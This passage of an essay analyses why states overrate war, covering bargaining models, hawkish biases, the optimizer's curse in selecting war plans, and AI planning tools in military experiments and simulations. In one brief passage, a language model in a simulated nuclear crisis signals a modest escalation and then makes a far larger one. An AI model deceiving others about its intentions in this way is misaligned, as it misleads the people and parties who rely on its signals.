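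Fey and Ramsay derive two general results from models of this kind, for strategies that don't involve randomizing. First, if at least one type of one country is optimistic, every equilibrium has some chance of war, and if no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Second, whenever war is possible, some wars occur without mutual optimism. The second result also holds for leaders who ignore some information in the consistent way described above.

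Whether reasoning about the opponent lowers or raises a leader's estimate therefore depends on whether war requires both sides' consent. If it does, the enemy's willingness to fight should lower the estimate. If either side can start the war alone, the leader should reason from the enemy's restraint, which raises the estimate when the strongest enemies are the ones that attack. Restraint lowered type B's estimate in the first example only because type B's gas masks made the aggressive enemy the easiest one to beat.

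A leader who fails to connect the enemy's strength with the rest of the decision can be too optimistic whoever is able to start the war. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes two states that each have either large resources or none, with equal probability. The winner of a war takes everything, minus a cost, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose that the large resources are worth 100 and the cost is 40, and that a rich state beats a poor one 80 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.)

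A poor state has a 20 percent chance of beating a rich enemy and a 50 percent chance of beating another poor one, or 35 percent on average. Winning is worth 60 against a rich enemy and −40 against a poor one, which has nothing to take, so it is worth 10 on average. Multiplying the two averages gives war a value of 3.5, slightly better than the zero the state would get from peace. The true value is −4, because the state is more likely to win against the enemy that is not worth fighting. The paper proves that multiplying the averages always overstates the value of war if stronger enemies are both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat.

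### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Many crises fall between these two extremes. A country can't veto a war that its enemy wants, but it can usually make a better offer. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar started from this point in their reply to the 2007 paper. They think optimism does cause war between rational states, and that the standard bargaining model shows how.

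In their model, one state is happy with the current division of the prize and the other isn't. The satisfied state makes a single offer, which the dissatisfied state either accepts or answers with war. Only the dissatisfied state knows whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose that a strong challenger would win 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and that war costs each side 0.1. (The numbers are again invented.) A strong challenger will accept no less than 0.65, and a weak one no less than 0.15. The satisfied state can offer 0.65, which guarantees peace and leaves it with 0.35. Or it can offer 0.15, which leaves it with 0.85 if the challenger is weak and a war worth 0.15 if the challenger is strong. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 on average, so it takes the risk. The low offer is better as long as the chance of a strong challenger is below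 about 71 percent.

Slantchev and Tarar call the satisfied state optimistic when that chance is low enough that the state makes the low offer, and they call the challenger optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic.

They also criticize the consent model because it lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. Suppose each country has an even chance of winning and would lose 1/4 by fighting, so war is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each. If the settlement gives one country 4/5 and the other 1/5, the second prefers war, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first can prevent it by choosing the settlement. Neither side has private information in this case, so the peace does not depend on what either country infers from its enemy's willingness to fight. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as an account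 of real crises, in which a dissatisfied state can usually attack. In the 2007 paper, though, Fey and Ramsay present their assumptions as a way to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, not as conditions that every crisis meets.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that a weak state in a crisis has a reason to bluff, because it may get better terms by looking ready for war. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, agreeing to the deal is a clear sign that someone expects to profit from it. The weak state's enemy should therefore learn less from its apparent willingness to fight than Alice learns from Bob's willingness to trade.

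In a later answer to the same puzzle, *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) adds that a state may care so much about an issue that it is willing to fight without expecting to win. When Russia ordered general mobilization in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials had high resolve but lacked confidence in victory, so their decision wasn't strong evidence that Russia's military prospects were good. If so, the Germans could reasonably remain optimistic. However, the 2007 theorem already allows each side's cost of fighting to be private, so high resolve can't cause a war if the theorem's other conditions hold. For war to occur, one of those conditions has to fail, for instance because either side can attack alone.

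Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, responded that Slantchev and Tarar had made their result true by definition, because they count the satisfied state as optimistic exactly when it is willing to risk war. This objection seems right. In the numerical example, suppose the satisfied state thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the challenger is strong. It gives itself only a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and it would rather secure peace with the generous offer than fight. It still makes the low offer, because that is worth 0.36 on average and the generous offer is worth 0.35. Slantchev and Tarar would call this state optimistic, but it is just taking a slightly favorable gamble.

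Fey and Ramsay also object that a challenger who knows the true odds can't be optimistic about them. They show that if the challenger is even slightly unsure of the satisfied state's strength, weak challengers will sometimes fight too, so war and mutual optimism no longer coincide exactly. But the probability that a weak challenger fights shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does, so a close link between war and mutual optimism could survive.

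Much of this dispute is about what "optimism" should mean. Both sides accept that rational states with private information can end up at war in the bargaining model. But the satisfied state doesn't overrate its decision in that model. When it thinks that strong and weak challengers are equally likely, it expects 0.5 from the low offer after allowing for the risk of war, and it averages 0.5 over many crises.

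### What the opponent's behavior can't correct

In all of these models, each country has only one way to fight, so it never chooses among its own plans. It also knows exactly how its chances depend on the situation, so its estimates already allow for everything it is unsure about, unlike those of a face-value chooser. A real general staff may compare a dozen plans, with different errors in its estimate of each, and recommend the one that looks best.

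A change to the second three-type example shows the difference. Suppose a type A country has correctly inferred that an enemy that isn't attacking must be a C. It has ten plans for exploiting the C's weakness, but none would actually work, so its chance of winning is 50 percent with any of them. Its staff's estimates of these chances are unbiased, with noise σ = 0.1. Because the highest of ten errors averages 1.54σ, the best-looking plan will appear to have about a 65 percent chance of success on average. With a war cost of 0.1, the country expects 0.55 from attacking and 0.5 from settling, so it attacks, but on average it gets only 0.4.

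This country has not misjudged its opponent. It can infer the enemy's type from the enemy's restraint, but all ten plans are for use against that same type, so it cannot infer from the restraint that the top plan ranks first because of a lucky error.

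## The view that the optimism is psychological

The staff in the last example judged its ten plans without bias and still led its country into a bad war. Many psychologists and political scientists doubt that real staffs are unbiased. They think people overrate their own abilities and prospects, so a general staff would be too optimistic about all ten plans, including the nine it turned down.

### Biases that favor the hawk

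In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. They argue that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently discovered, seven of which they list, would make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

Positive illusions make fighting look better than it is. People overrate their skill, their control over events and their chances of a good outcome. In one experiment, participants pressed a button to try to make a color appear on a screen, and they believed they had substantial control even when a computer determined the result. Professional financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were.

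Other biases make a settlement look worse than it is. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so each side in a negotiation feels its own concessions more than the other side's. In a classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students without one valued it at $3.50. Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli peace plan when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. Kahneman and Renshon expect the leaders of a losing side to fight on for similar reasons. When Israel was considering whether to return the Sinai to Egypt, hawks stressed how useful the territory would be in a war and paid less attention to the chance that returning it would prevent one.

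The last two biases make conflicts escalate. People tend to attribute an opponent's hostile acts to its character rather than its circumstances, and they assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. During the Korean War, the American secretary of state Dean Acheson thought it must have been clear to China that the UN forces advancing towards its border meant it no harm, but China intervened with almost 800,000 troops.

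The blog post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* criticizes Kahneman and Renshon for not asking whether each bias on their list could also favor doves. Loss aversion probably could. Most people refuse a gamble with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $200, so a leader who is content with the status quo may refuse to gamble on a war of conquest. Kahneman and Renshon are themselves cautious about the claim that biases favor hawks. The experiments they rely on mostly didn't involve conflict, and they say they found "no deep reason" for the pattern.

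History seems to offer more direct support. In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, the political scientist Dominic Johnson finds overconfidence before wars from ancient Greece to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia and many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. Johnson thinks states also exaggerate the threats they face, so a state with both biases sees more enemies than it has and thinks it can beat them.

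But every case on Johnson's list is a war, so selection alone could produce the same pattern. Johnson points out that defenders were overconfident too. Selection could also explain this. Although defenders didn't choose to attack, many could have given in, and the more pessimistic ones may have done so. One of Kahneman and Renshon's examples has the same weakness. Entrepreneurs who had started small businesses typically put their chances of success at 80 percent or more, when only about a third of small businesses succeed. The survey left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided the odds were too poor.

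### A wargame with overconfident attackers

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and war experimentally in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They recruited 200 players from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students. Each player ran a fictional country for six rounds. In each round, players divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash, and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. No single strategy was best. Players were paid for taking part and expected a bonus if they won.

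Before the game, each player predicted their rank among the 200. Players who went on to make unprovoked attacks had predicted an average rank of 60, compared with 75 for those who avoided war. According to Kahneman and Renshon, the link between overconfidence and attacks was statistically significant only for men.

The gap between 60 and 75 would be unsurprising even if the players as a group had no bias, so it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the attacks. Suppose that all 200 players are equally skilled, so each should expect to finish about 100th. Their predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20 places, and the most hopeful third of them attack. (These figures are invented.) On average, the attackers will have predicted that they would finish 79th, and everyone else 111th. The attackers look overconfident by more than 20 places, although the average prediction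 across all the players is right.

The peaceful players' predictions are better evidence of a psychological bias. If selection were the whole explanation, they should have been too modest on average, like the peaceful players in the example, who predicted 111th. In the real game they predicted 75th. Attackers and peaceful players both placed themselves well above the middle, and they can't all have been right, because the actual positions of 200 players must average 100.5.

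These rankings still need careful interpretation. Kahneman and Renshon call it a statistical impossibility that 94 percent of university professors in one survey thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. It is possible if the other 6 percent are bad enough to pull the average below everyone else. Similarly, a wargame player who thought 60th place was the most likely result, but saw some risk of finishing near the bottom, could honestly have written down 60.

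The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. This is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, because the optimists attacked more often and the attacks themselves may have caused their poor results.

### Estimates from before the choice

To separate selection from psychology, a researcher would need to collect everyone's estimates of every option before anyone chooses. If the estimates are too high on average across all the options, the bias is psychological. If they are right on average and only the estimates of the chosen options are too high, the cause is selection. When both causes are present, the average error across all the options measures the psychological bias, and selection accounts for any further error in the chosen ones.

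The average bidder's error and the winner's error can even be in opposite directions. In the coin-jar auctions that Thaler describes, bidders underestimated the value of the jars on average, but the winning bids were still too high.

The timing of an estimate matters because deciding may itself change people's judgment. Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue in *The Rubicon Theory of War* that people's susceptibility to bias shifts once they have decided, which could explain why states are fearful in peacetime but confident on the eve of war. An estimate made after the decision could therefore be too high because of selection, a lasting bias or the decision itself.

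Transport economists have had almost the same argument about roads and railways, which tend to cost more and deliver less than their planners forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed deliberate misrepresentation, arguing that honest errors would be centered closer to zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, did not deny that some promoters lie, but replied that honest errors would be centered on zero only across all proposed projects, including those never built. They proved this for any selection process that favors projects with more promising forecasts, and showed that a stricter threshold makes the chosen projects disappoint more.

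Eliasson and Fosgerau didn't have both forecasts and outcomes for rejected projects, so they couldn't measure how much selection contributed. But they found a prediction that researchers can check with completed projects alone. If forecast errors add to the true payoff, selection should produce a smaller overestimate for projects that turn out better. Finding this pattern wouldn't rule out a psychological bias, because the pattern would remain if the same amount of optimism were added to every forecast.

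They also point out that a project rarely gets a detailed forecast unless somebody already thinks it is promising. The same is probably true of war plans. If junior officers discard the unpromising ideas before the general staff sees them, estimates for the plans that remain may be too high on average even without any psychological bias. A fair test for that bias would have to include the discarded ideas.

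Wars pose a further difficulty because nobody finds out how a rejected war would have gone. Researchers can get around this by asking questions that have a right answer whether or not the war is fought.

### What officials believe before they choose

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements were true. The officials were studying at four military colleges, and 73 percent were serving in the armed forces. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, and together they made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller number were forecasts.

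The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50 percent to everything.

These figures measure excessive certainty, which can exist without optimism. They also contain a selection effect, because the judgments are sorted by size. If an official who knew nothing picked percentages at random for a set of statements, half of them true, the average answer would be 50 percent, which is exactly right. But only half of the statements given 90 percent would be true, and so would half of those given 10 percent. Friedman's officials knew more than this, but noise in their judgments could explain much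 of the gap between 90 and 57. The gap still shows that they made too little allowance for the noise. That supports the selection argument, which assumes that decision-makers take their estimates more or less at face value.

Another part of the study gives better evidence of a bias that exists before any choice. Friedman asked some officials for the chances that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions with reversed versions like these, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 for 244 of them. Nobody selected these answers, so selection can't explain the excess.

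Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, and that this could contribute to mutual optimism. It would do so if leaders usually ask whether an attack will succeed. If they asked whether it will fail, the same bias would presumably make them too pessimistic, because the officials leaned towards whatever statement they were given rather than towards their own side.

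None of the figures measure how officials judge their own plans, or how they compare a war with a settlement. Friedman also warns that the surveys captured quick intuitions, and that officials put more effort into real decisions. Organizations may correct their members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts had been too cautious.

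Some of the officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they began. This training helped, as their average squared error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't done the reading. But the officials were still too confident, since answering 50 percent every time would have given an error of 0.250.

### Why overconfidence might survive

*Fortune Favours the Bold*, by Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman, uses a simulation to test whether overconfident states disappear, as one might expect if overconfidence makes them fight wars they lose. By default, the simulation starts with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state has resources R and a fixed confidence factor α, and it believes its resources are αR. A state with an α of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is, while its neighbors see its true strength. At the start,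 the median α is 1, so the typical state is unbiased.

In each round, every state collects resources from its provinces and looks for the neighbor it is most likely to defeat. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is better than 50 percent, which happens when the neighbor's resources are less than αR. The actual resources determine the odds of winning, and the winner takes one province from the loser. The simulation usually runs until only one state is left.

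When war carried no extra costs, overconfident states came to predominate under every combination of settings the researchers tried. The final median α ranged from 1.05 to 3.09 and averaged 1.61. Moderate overconfidence worked best, and states with an extremely high α did badly.

The researchers give three reasons. They call the first the lottery effect. Overconfident states lose more wars, but they also fight more, and a few of them win several in a row. Those states gain provinces, which provide more resources for the next war. Unbiased states are more likely to fight only when a stronger neighbor attacks them, so they gradually shrink.

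Overconfident states also end up attacking weak neighbors together without planning to. The weakest state in an area tends to attract several attackers at once and has to divide its resources to fight them all. States that attack often are more likely to be among the attackers.

The third reason is that unbiased states are cautious when every state attacks only with a large advantage. This caution increases the benefit of overconfidence, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because the standard rule requires only better-than-even odds to attack. If states attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do best.

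These results depend on mistakes doing little harm. A state that attacks with a 40 percent chance of winning loses only a fifth of a province on average, and in the standard version fighting uses up no resources. When the researchers made each side lose resources in proportion to what its opponent committed, the winning level of overconfidence fell as those losses rose. The weak states also can't form defensive alliances, which would reduce the advantage of attacking. Johnson and his colleagues think overconfidence is probably no longer an advantage today.

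The simulation offers a reason why a psychological bias might exist, but it isn't evidence that leaders have one. It also involves a different kind of selection from the optimizer's curse. Optimistic states survive, and new states that break away from them inherit their confidence, but no individual state becomes more optimistic. The survivors would overestimate their chances against every neighbor, including those they decide not to attack, so the test described above would correctly classify their optimism as psychological.

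### How the two sources add up

Selection and psychology can both inflate the same estimate. In the earlier example of one war and one settlement, the true payoff of war had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the estimate also had a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose the staff also overrate every war by a fixed amount, including wars the agent decides against.

| Bias in every estimate | Crises in which the agent fights | Average payoff it expects | Average payoff it gets | Overestimate | Part due to selection |
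|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.96 | −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.13 | −0.44 | 1.56 | 0.56 |

The part of the overestimate due to selection shrinks as the bias grows, because an optimistic agent needs a smaller error in war's favor before a war looks worth fighting. A bias of 1 therefore raises the overestimate by only 0.65. But the agent fights about twice as many wars, and the wars are worse. Its total loss compared with always settling is about eleven times as large as without the bias.

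When the agent has already decided to fight and is only choosing a plan, the two sources of optimism add exactly. If a staff compares ten equally good plans and overrates each by 1, the ranking stays the same, and the expected disappointment is 1 plus the usual 1.54σ.

Excessive certainty of the kind Friedman measured could make selection more harmful without raising the average estimate. An official who is too sure of every judgment would, like Van den Steen's rational agents, correct too little for selection.

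Training that removed the whole bias would move the agent from the bottom row of the table to the top one. The agent would then fight about half as often but would still overestimate the wars it fought by 0.92.

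## Are aggressive plans more numerous or harder to estimate than peaceful ones?

In the earlier example of one war and one settlement, an agent with no psychological bias still overrated the wars it fought by 0.92. A general staff usually writes several plans and may send the leader only the best one, which gives overestimates more chances to make war look attractive. Diplomats can draft several settlements too. Whether selection favors war therefore depends on how many plans of each kind a government compares and how noisy its estimates of each kind are.

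### When only the best plan reaches the leader

Suppose every war plan is truly worth 1 less than the settlement, and the leader knows what the settlement is worth. The staff's estimates are unbiased, with independent errors and a noise of 1. The leader sees only the plan with the highest estimate, and fights if it looks better than settling. (These values are invented.)

| War plans the staff compare | Chance that the best one looks better than settling | Average payoff the leader then expects | Payoff the leader gets |
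|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | +0.53 | −1 |
| 3 | 40% | +0.57 | −1 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.71 | −1 |
| 300 | almost 100% | +1.88 | −1 |

Each plan has an 84 percent chance of looking worse than the settlement. The chance that ten plans all look worse is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent, so the leader mistakenly fights in the other 82 percent of crises.

The leader would have trouble noticing this from the reports. When a war looks worthwhile, the average estimate is +0.57 if the staff compared three plans and +0.71 if they compared ten. The estimates are similar, but the staff that compared ten plans start twice as many bad wars. The leader also needs to know how many plans the staff rejected.

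The extra plans make war look better because only war has them. Suppose the settlement's value is also estimated with a noise of 1. With one war plan and one proposed settlement, war looks better 24 percent of the time. With ten war plans and one settlement, it looks better 68 percent of the time. But with ten of each, the figure falls to 11 percent, lower than with one of each. Choosing the best of ten now inflates both estimates equally on average, and the highest of ten errors varies less than a single error, so the settlement, which is truly better by 1, looks better more often.

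Governments may well compare more war plans than settlements. Armed forces employ people to write war plans, and these planners don't need the enemy's agreement, whereas a settlement is only an option if the other side might accept it. The almost endless variations in a settlement's terms, such as moving a proposed border one kilometer at a time, hardly count as separate options, because an error about one applies to nearly all of them.

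### Hundreds of plans in an hour

The numbers 3, 10 and 300 in the table roughly match results from a 2025 US Air Force experiment. This was DASH-2, the second in a series in which software companies build planning tools and military staff test them. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem.

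Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general involved in the program told Breaking Defense that the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley says the software was about as accurate as the human staff, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

A subtle mistake can do more harm when there are more plans to choose from. Suppose 30 percent of plans have a hidden flaw, and a flawed plan looks better by 1 on average because it leaves out something expensive. If the noise in the estimates is also 1, the best-looking plan is flawed 47 percent of the time when there are three plans, 65 percent when there are ten, and about 90 percent when there are 300. A staff that checked a random sample would still find that about 70 percent were sound.

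The tools did better in DASH-3, later the same year. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes the program's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. Human staff took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

The contest was uneven. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the organizers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company behind the best tool had carefully converted all of them into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational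 use.

Both experiments concerned how to fight, not whether to fight. In DASH-2, the task was to match weapons to already identified targets. The DASH-3 problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. None of the tools had to compare an attack with a settlement. The official accounts also don't compare any plan's predicted payoff with its realized payoff. A viable plan is one that staff could carry out, but it may still achieve much less than estimated.

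The Air Force has since connected several of these tools. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a follow-up experiment, MASH, in which software recommended actions against a target, ranked the weapons for each action and then added supporting forces. Ohlund wants computers to "ruminate over every possible multi-domain effect" and give commanders a list of options.

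Choosing the best-looking option at each step of a plan can produce more optimism than choosing among a few complete plans. Suppose software chooses the best-looking of ten equally good options at each of three steps, and each step contributes equally to the noise in the estimate of the whole plan. The software is in effect picking the best-looking of 1,000 combinations. If the noise in the whole plan's estimate has standard deviation σ, the finished plan looks 2.67σ too good on average, compared with 1.54σ for a choice among ten complete plans. A commander who received a short list of such plans would see only a few of the options that the software had compared.

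### What wider search gains

So far we have assumed that every war plan is equally bad, so looking at more of them could only mislead the leader. In reality some plans are better than others, and a wider search is more likely to find the good ones.

Suppose the true values of war plans still average 1 less than the settlement, but now have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average results for the best-looking plan at two levels of noise.

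| Plans compared | Estimate (noise 1) | True value (noise 1) | Estimate (noise 3) | True value (noise 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +1.68 | −0.73 |
| 10 | +1.18 | +0.09 | +3.87 | −0.51 |
| 100 | +2.55 | +0.77 | +6.93 | −0.21 |

With a noise of 1, comparing ten plans instead of one raises the true value of the best-looking plan from −1 to +0.09, slightly better than settling. The staff overrate that plan by 1.09, compared with 1.54 if all the plans were equally good. Smith and Winkler also found less overrating when they spread out the true values of their options.

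As in the example of a single war, the best-looking plan's lead over the average plan is part real and part luck, in the ratio of the variance of true values (τ²) to the variance of the noise (σ²). When τ and σ are both 1, half of every gain from further search is real. When σ is 3 and τ is still 1, only a tenth is real, and the staff would have to compare more than 700 plans before the best-looking one was, on average, as good as the settlement, though they would expect it to be worth about 9.

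Experiments with simulated robots show both outcomes. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied planners that predict the results of many possible movements and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. One planner failed in 20 of 64 attempts to push a block into position. In 17 of those failures, it gave a known solution a better score than any of the 900 candidates the researchers had recorded, so its search had missed a good solution that it would have scored well.

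On tasks such as opening a door, the failures came from the scoring. The scores separated successes from failures well when the researchers applied them to real outcomes, but did little better than chance on the planner's own predictions. Searching four times as widely didn't improve the real results on these tasks. The robot solved 127 of 168 new tasks by carrying out the average of 30 similar human-provided or scripted demonstrations, but at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations. When Jia and colleagues degraded the model used for the block-pushing task and changed nothing else, most of its failures became scoring failures too.

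Military planning may need a wide search even more than block-pushing does, because there are so many possible plans. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, written for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, for choosing where a defending force should place its platoons. Sixteen platoons can be placed across 14 locations in about two billion billion ways. The program generates and scores thousands of these arrangements, then groups similar ones together.

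With seven platoons, the fewest that could stop the attack, the program produced 51 groups of plans, and only two contained a winning plan. Someone who examined three groups at random would miss both 88 percent of the time. Experienced officers wouldn't choose at random, but they could still easily overlook a good plan. The winning plans won only in a simulation, and the researchers did not check the plans' scores against real battles.

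### Errors that every plan shares

The tables above assume that the errors in the estimates for different plans are independent. But staff usually evaluate all their plans using the same maps, intelligence about the enemy and assumptions about their own weapons. If the enemy has twice as many tanks as the staff think, every plan will probably look too good.

An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one ranks first. Jia and colleagues make the same point about their robots, saying that only errors that differ between candidates affect the choice. If the plans are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the overestimate expected from independent errors is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, so the best-looking of ten plans seems 0.77σ better than it is instead of 1.54σ.

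But the shared error does affect the comparison with the settlement, because the settlement doesn't have it. If ρ is 0.75 in the first example, with ten plans each truly worth −1 and a noise of 1, the leader fights in 40 percent of crises instead of 82, the same rate as with three independent plans. In those wars the leader expects +0.65 on average, so the average overestimate is 1.65. Errors specific to the chosen plan account for 0.86 of this, and the shared error for the other 0.79.

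The part due to the shared error is the satisficer's curse again, and writing more plans based on the same assumptions can't remove it.

New weapons can cause errors of this kind. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) describes a US Navy gun that fires projectiles using electromagnetism. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years, and officials called it revolutionary. But its barrels wore out quickly and it needed more power than many ships could supply, and the Navy cancelled it in 2021. Any war plans that relied on the gun would have been too optimistic for the same reason, even if the staff had ranked them correctly.

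Lin attributes errors in estimating weapons' effectiveness to psychology, military culture and competition for funding, so these errors may not average zero even across weapons that nobody chose to develop. Selection probably contributed too, since governments tend to fund the weapons that look most promising. Lin also notes that precision weapons and stealth aircraft were highly effective in the 1991 Gulf War.

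It isn't always obvious which errors the plans share. The Swedish program assumes that the enemy follows fixed routes whatever happens, and it ignores terrain and weather. Bad roads might slow the defenders under every plan. But the program searches for the arrangement that best exploits the assumed routes, and its plan for seven platoons puts five of them in one place. If the enemy went another way, that plan could suffer more than one that spread the platoons out.

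Several AI models scoring the same plans may not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among the more accurate ones. In one set of tests, two models from different companies gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Averaging the scores of such models would remove little of the noise, and a plan they all overrated would still come top.

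### Is war the noisier option?

A government could compare equal numbers of war plans and settlements and still favor war if its estimates of war were noisier. Suppose it has five of each, all equally valuable, but the typical error is twice as large for war plans as for settlements. A war plan will have the highest estimate 78 percent of the time. With only one of each, the war plan would rank first half the time, because a large error is as likely to lower its estimate as to raise it. With five of each, the government can choose the war plan with the highest estimate and ignore the ones that errors made look worse.

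War is probably harder to estimate than peace, because states hide some of their strengths and intentions. An enemy that knew about a new weapon, for example, could prepare for it. In one of the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a language model signaled a move rated 175 on an escalation scale and then made one rated 850. The models usually predicted their opponents' moves well, but sometimes made disastrous mistakes when it mattered most.

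The enemy also reacts to a plan. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 50 invented scenarios by keeping one side's plan fixed and letting the other side choose among several replies. The first side's average advantage, where 0.5 is even, was 0.516 against a single reply and fell to 0.479 when the enemy chose the best of 16. A staff that tested its plan against only one reply would have overrated it. This error isn't random noise, because an intelligent enemy lowers the value of most plans, so the staff would be too optimistic on average even before choosing among them. The scenarios and scores were very simple, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a real war.

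Settlements can be just as uncertain. A war may last months, while a treaty may have to last for decades, and its value depends on whether the other side cheats, who governs it in future and what it demands next. Some wars are also fairly predictable. A great power considering war with a tiny neighbor, for example, may have a better idea of how the fighting would go than of whether an agreement would hold. If the noise figures in the last example were reversed, a settlement would rank first 78 percent of the time.

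War is more likely to be the harder option to value when the alternative is the status quo, rather than a new treaty. A government that has lived with the status quo for thirty years knows roughly what it is worth, but it knows much less about the worth of a treaty that gives up territory or weapons.

Errors about war and peace can also partly cancel out when a government compares the two. An enemy that is stronger than expected will be harder to defeat, but it may also find it easier to break a treaty or demand better terms later, so the government would have overrated both options. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.41 if the errors were independent. Hidden strength may therefore distort the choice between war and peace less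 than it distorts the forecast of war.

These arguments rest on plausibility. To settle the question, someone would have to measure the errors in forecasts of wars and in forecasts of treaties, preferably for governments that were considering both.

### Do AI planners overrate the plans they choose?

AI agents should be easier to study than governments, because researchers can record every plan and its score, and can also run the rejected plans. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the payoffs that AI agents forecast for their own crisis plans with the actual outcomes.

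Several studies come close in some respects. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six language models took part in simulated disputes over Taiwan, Greenland and other subjects. Political science instructors wrote the lists of three to six actions of varying severity from which the models chose, so the instructors determined how many aggressive options there were. If four of six actions are aggressive, and all six are equally good and have equally noisy estimates, a model that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose an aggressive one two thirds of the time. In *IFPV* (2026), language models write their own military plans, and a simulator tests them against enemy countermoves. Even a plan that does well has been tested only in a simulated battle.

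The nearest thing to a test of forecasts against outcomes comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the next board position, used these predictions to choose among possible orders for one player, and ran the chosen orders in the real game.

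When the model was given the other players' upcoming moves, choosing among more candidate orders led to larger gains. With ten candidates, the best model did almost as well as a perfect simulator. When the model was given only its own player's orders, more candidates brought almost no benefit. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the actual gain did not. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern when estimates are very noisy.

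Another result from the same paper is more dramatic but isn't evidence of selection. The researchers had a program play complete sequences of moves against opponents simulated by language models. With three of the four models, the program finished about 83 percent of the sequences with at least as many supply centers as it started with. When the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game, that figure fell to about 40 percent.

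Nobody had picked these sequences for their scores, so the models must have been too optimistic about them in general. Part of the drop also came from replaying old orders on a changed board. The same program succeeded 65 percent of the time when it received the real board and could adapt. The optimism disappeared when the models received the other players' actual orders, which suggests that it came from wrong predictions of the opponents' moves.

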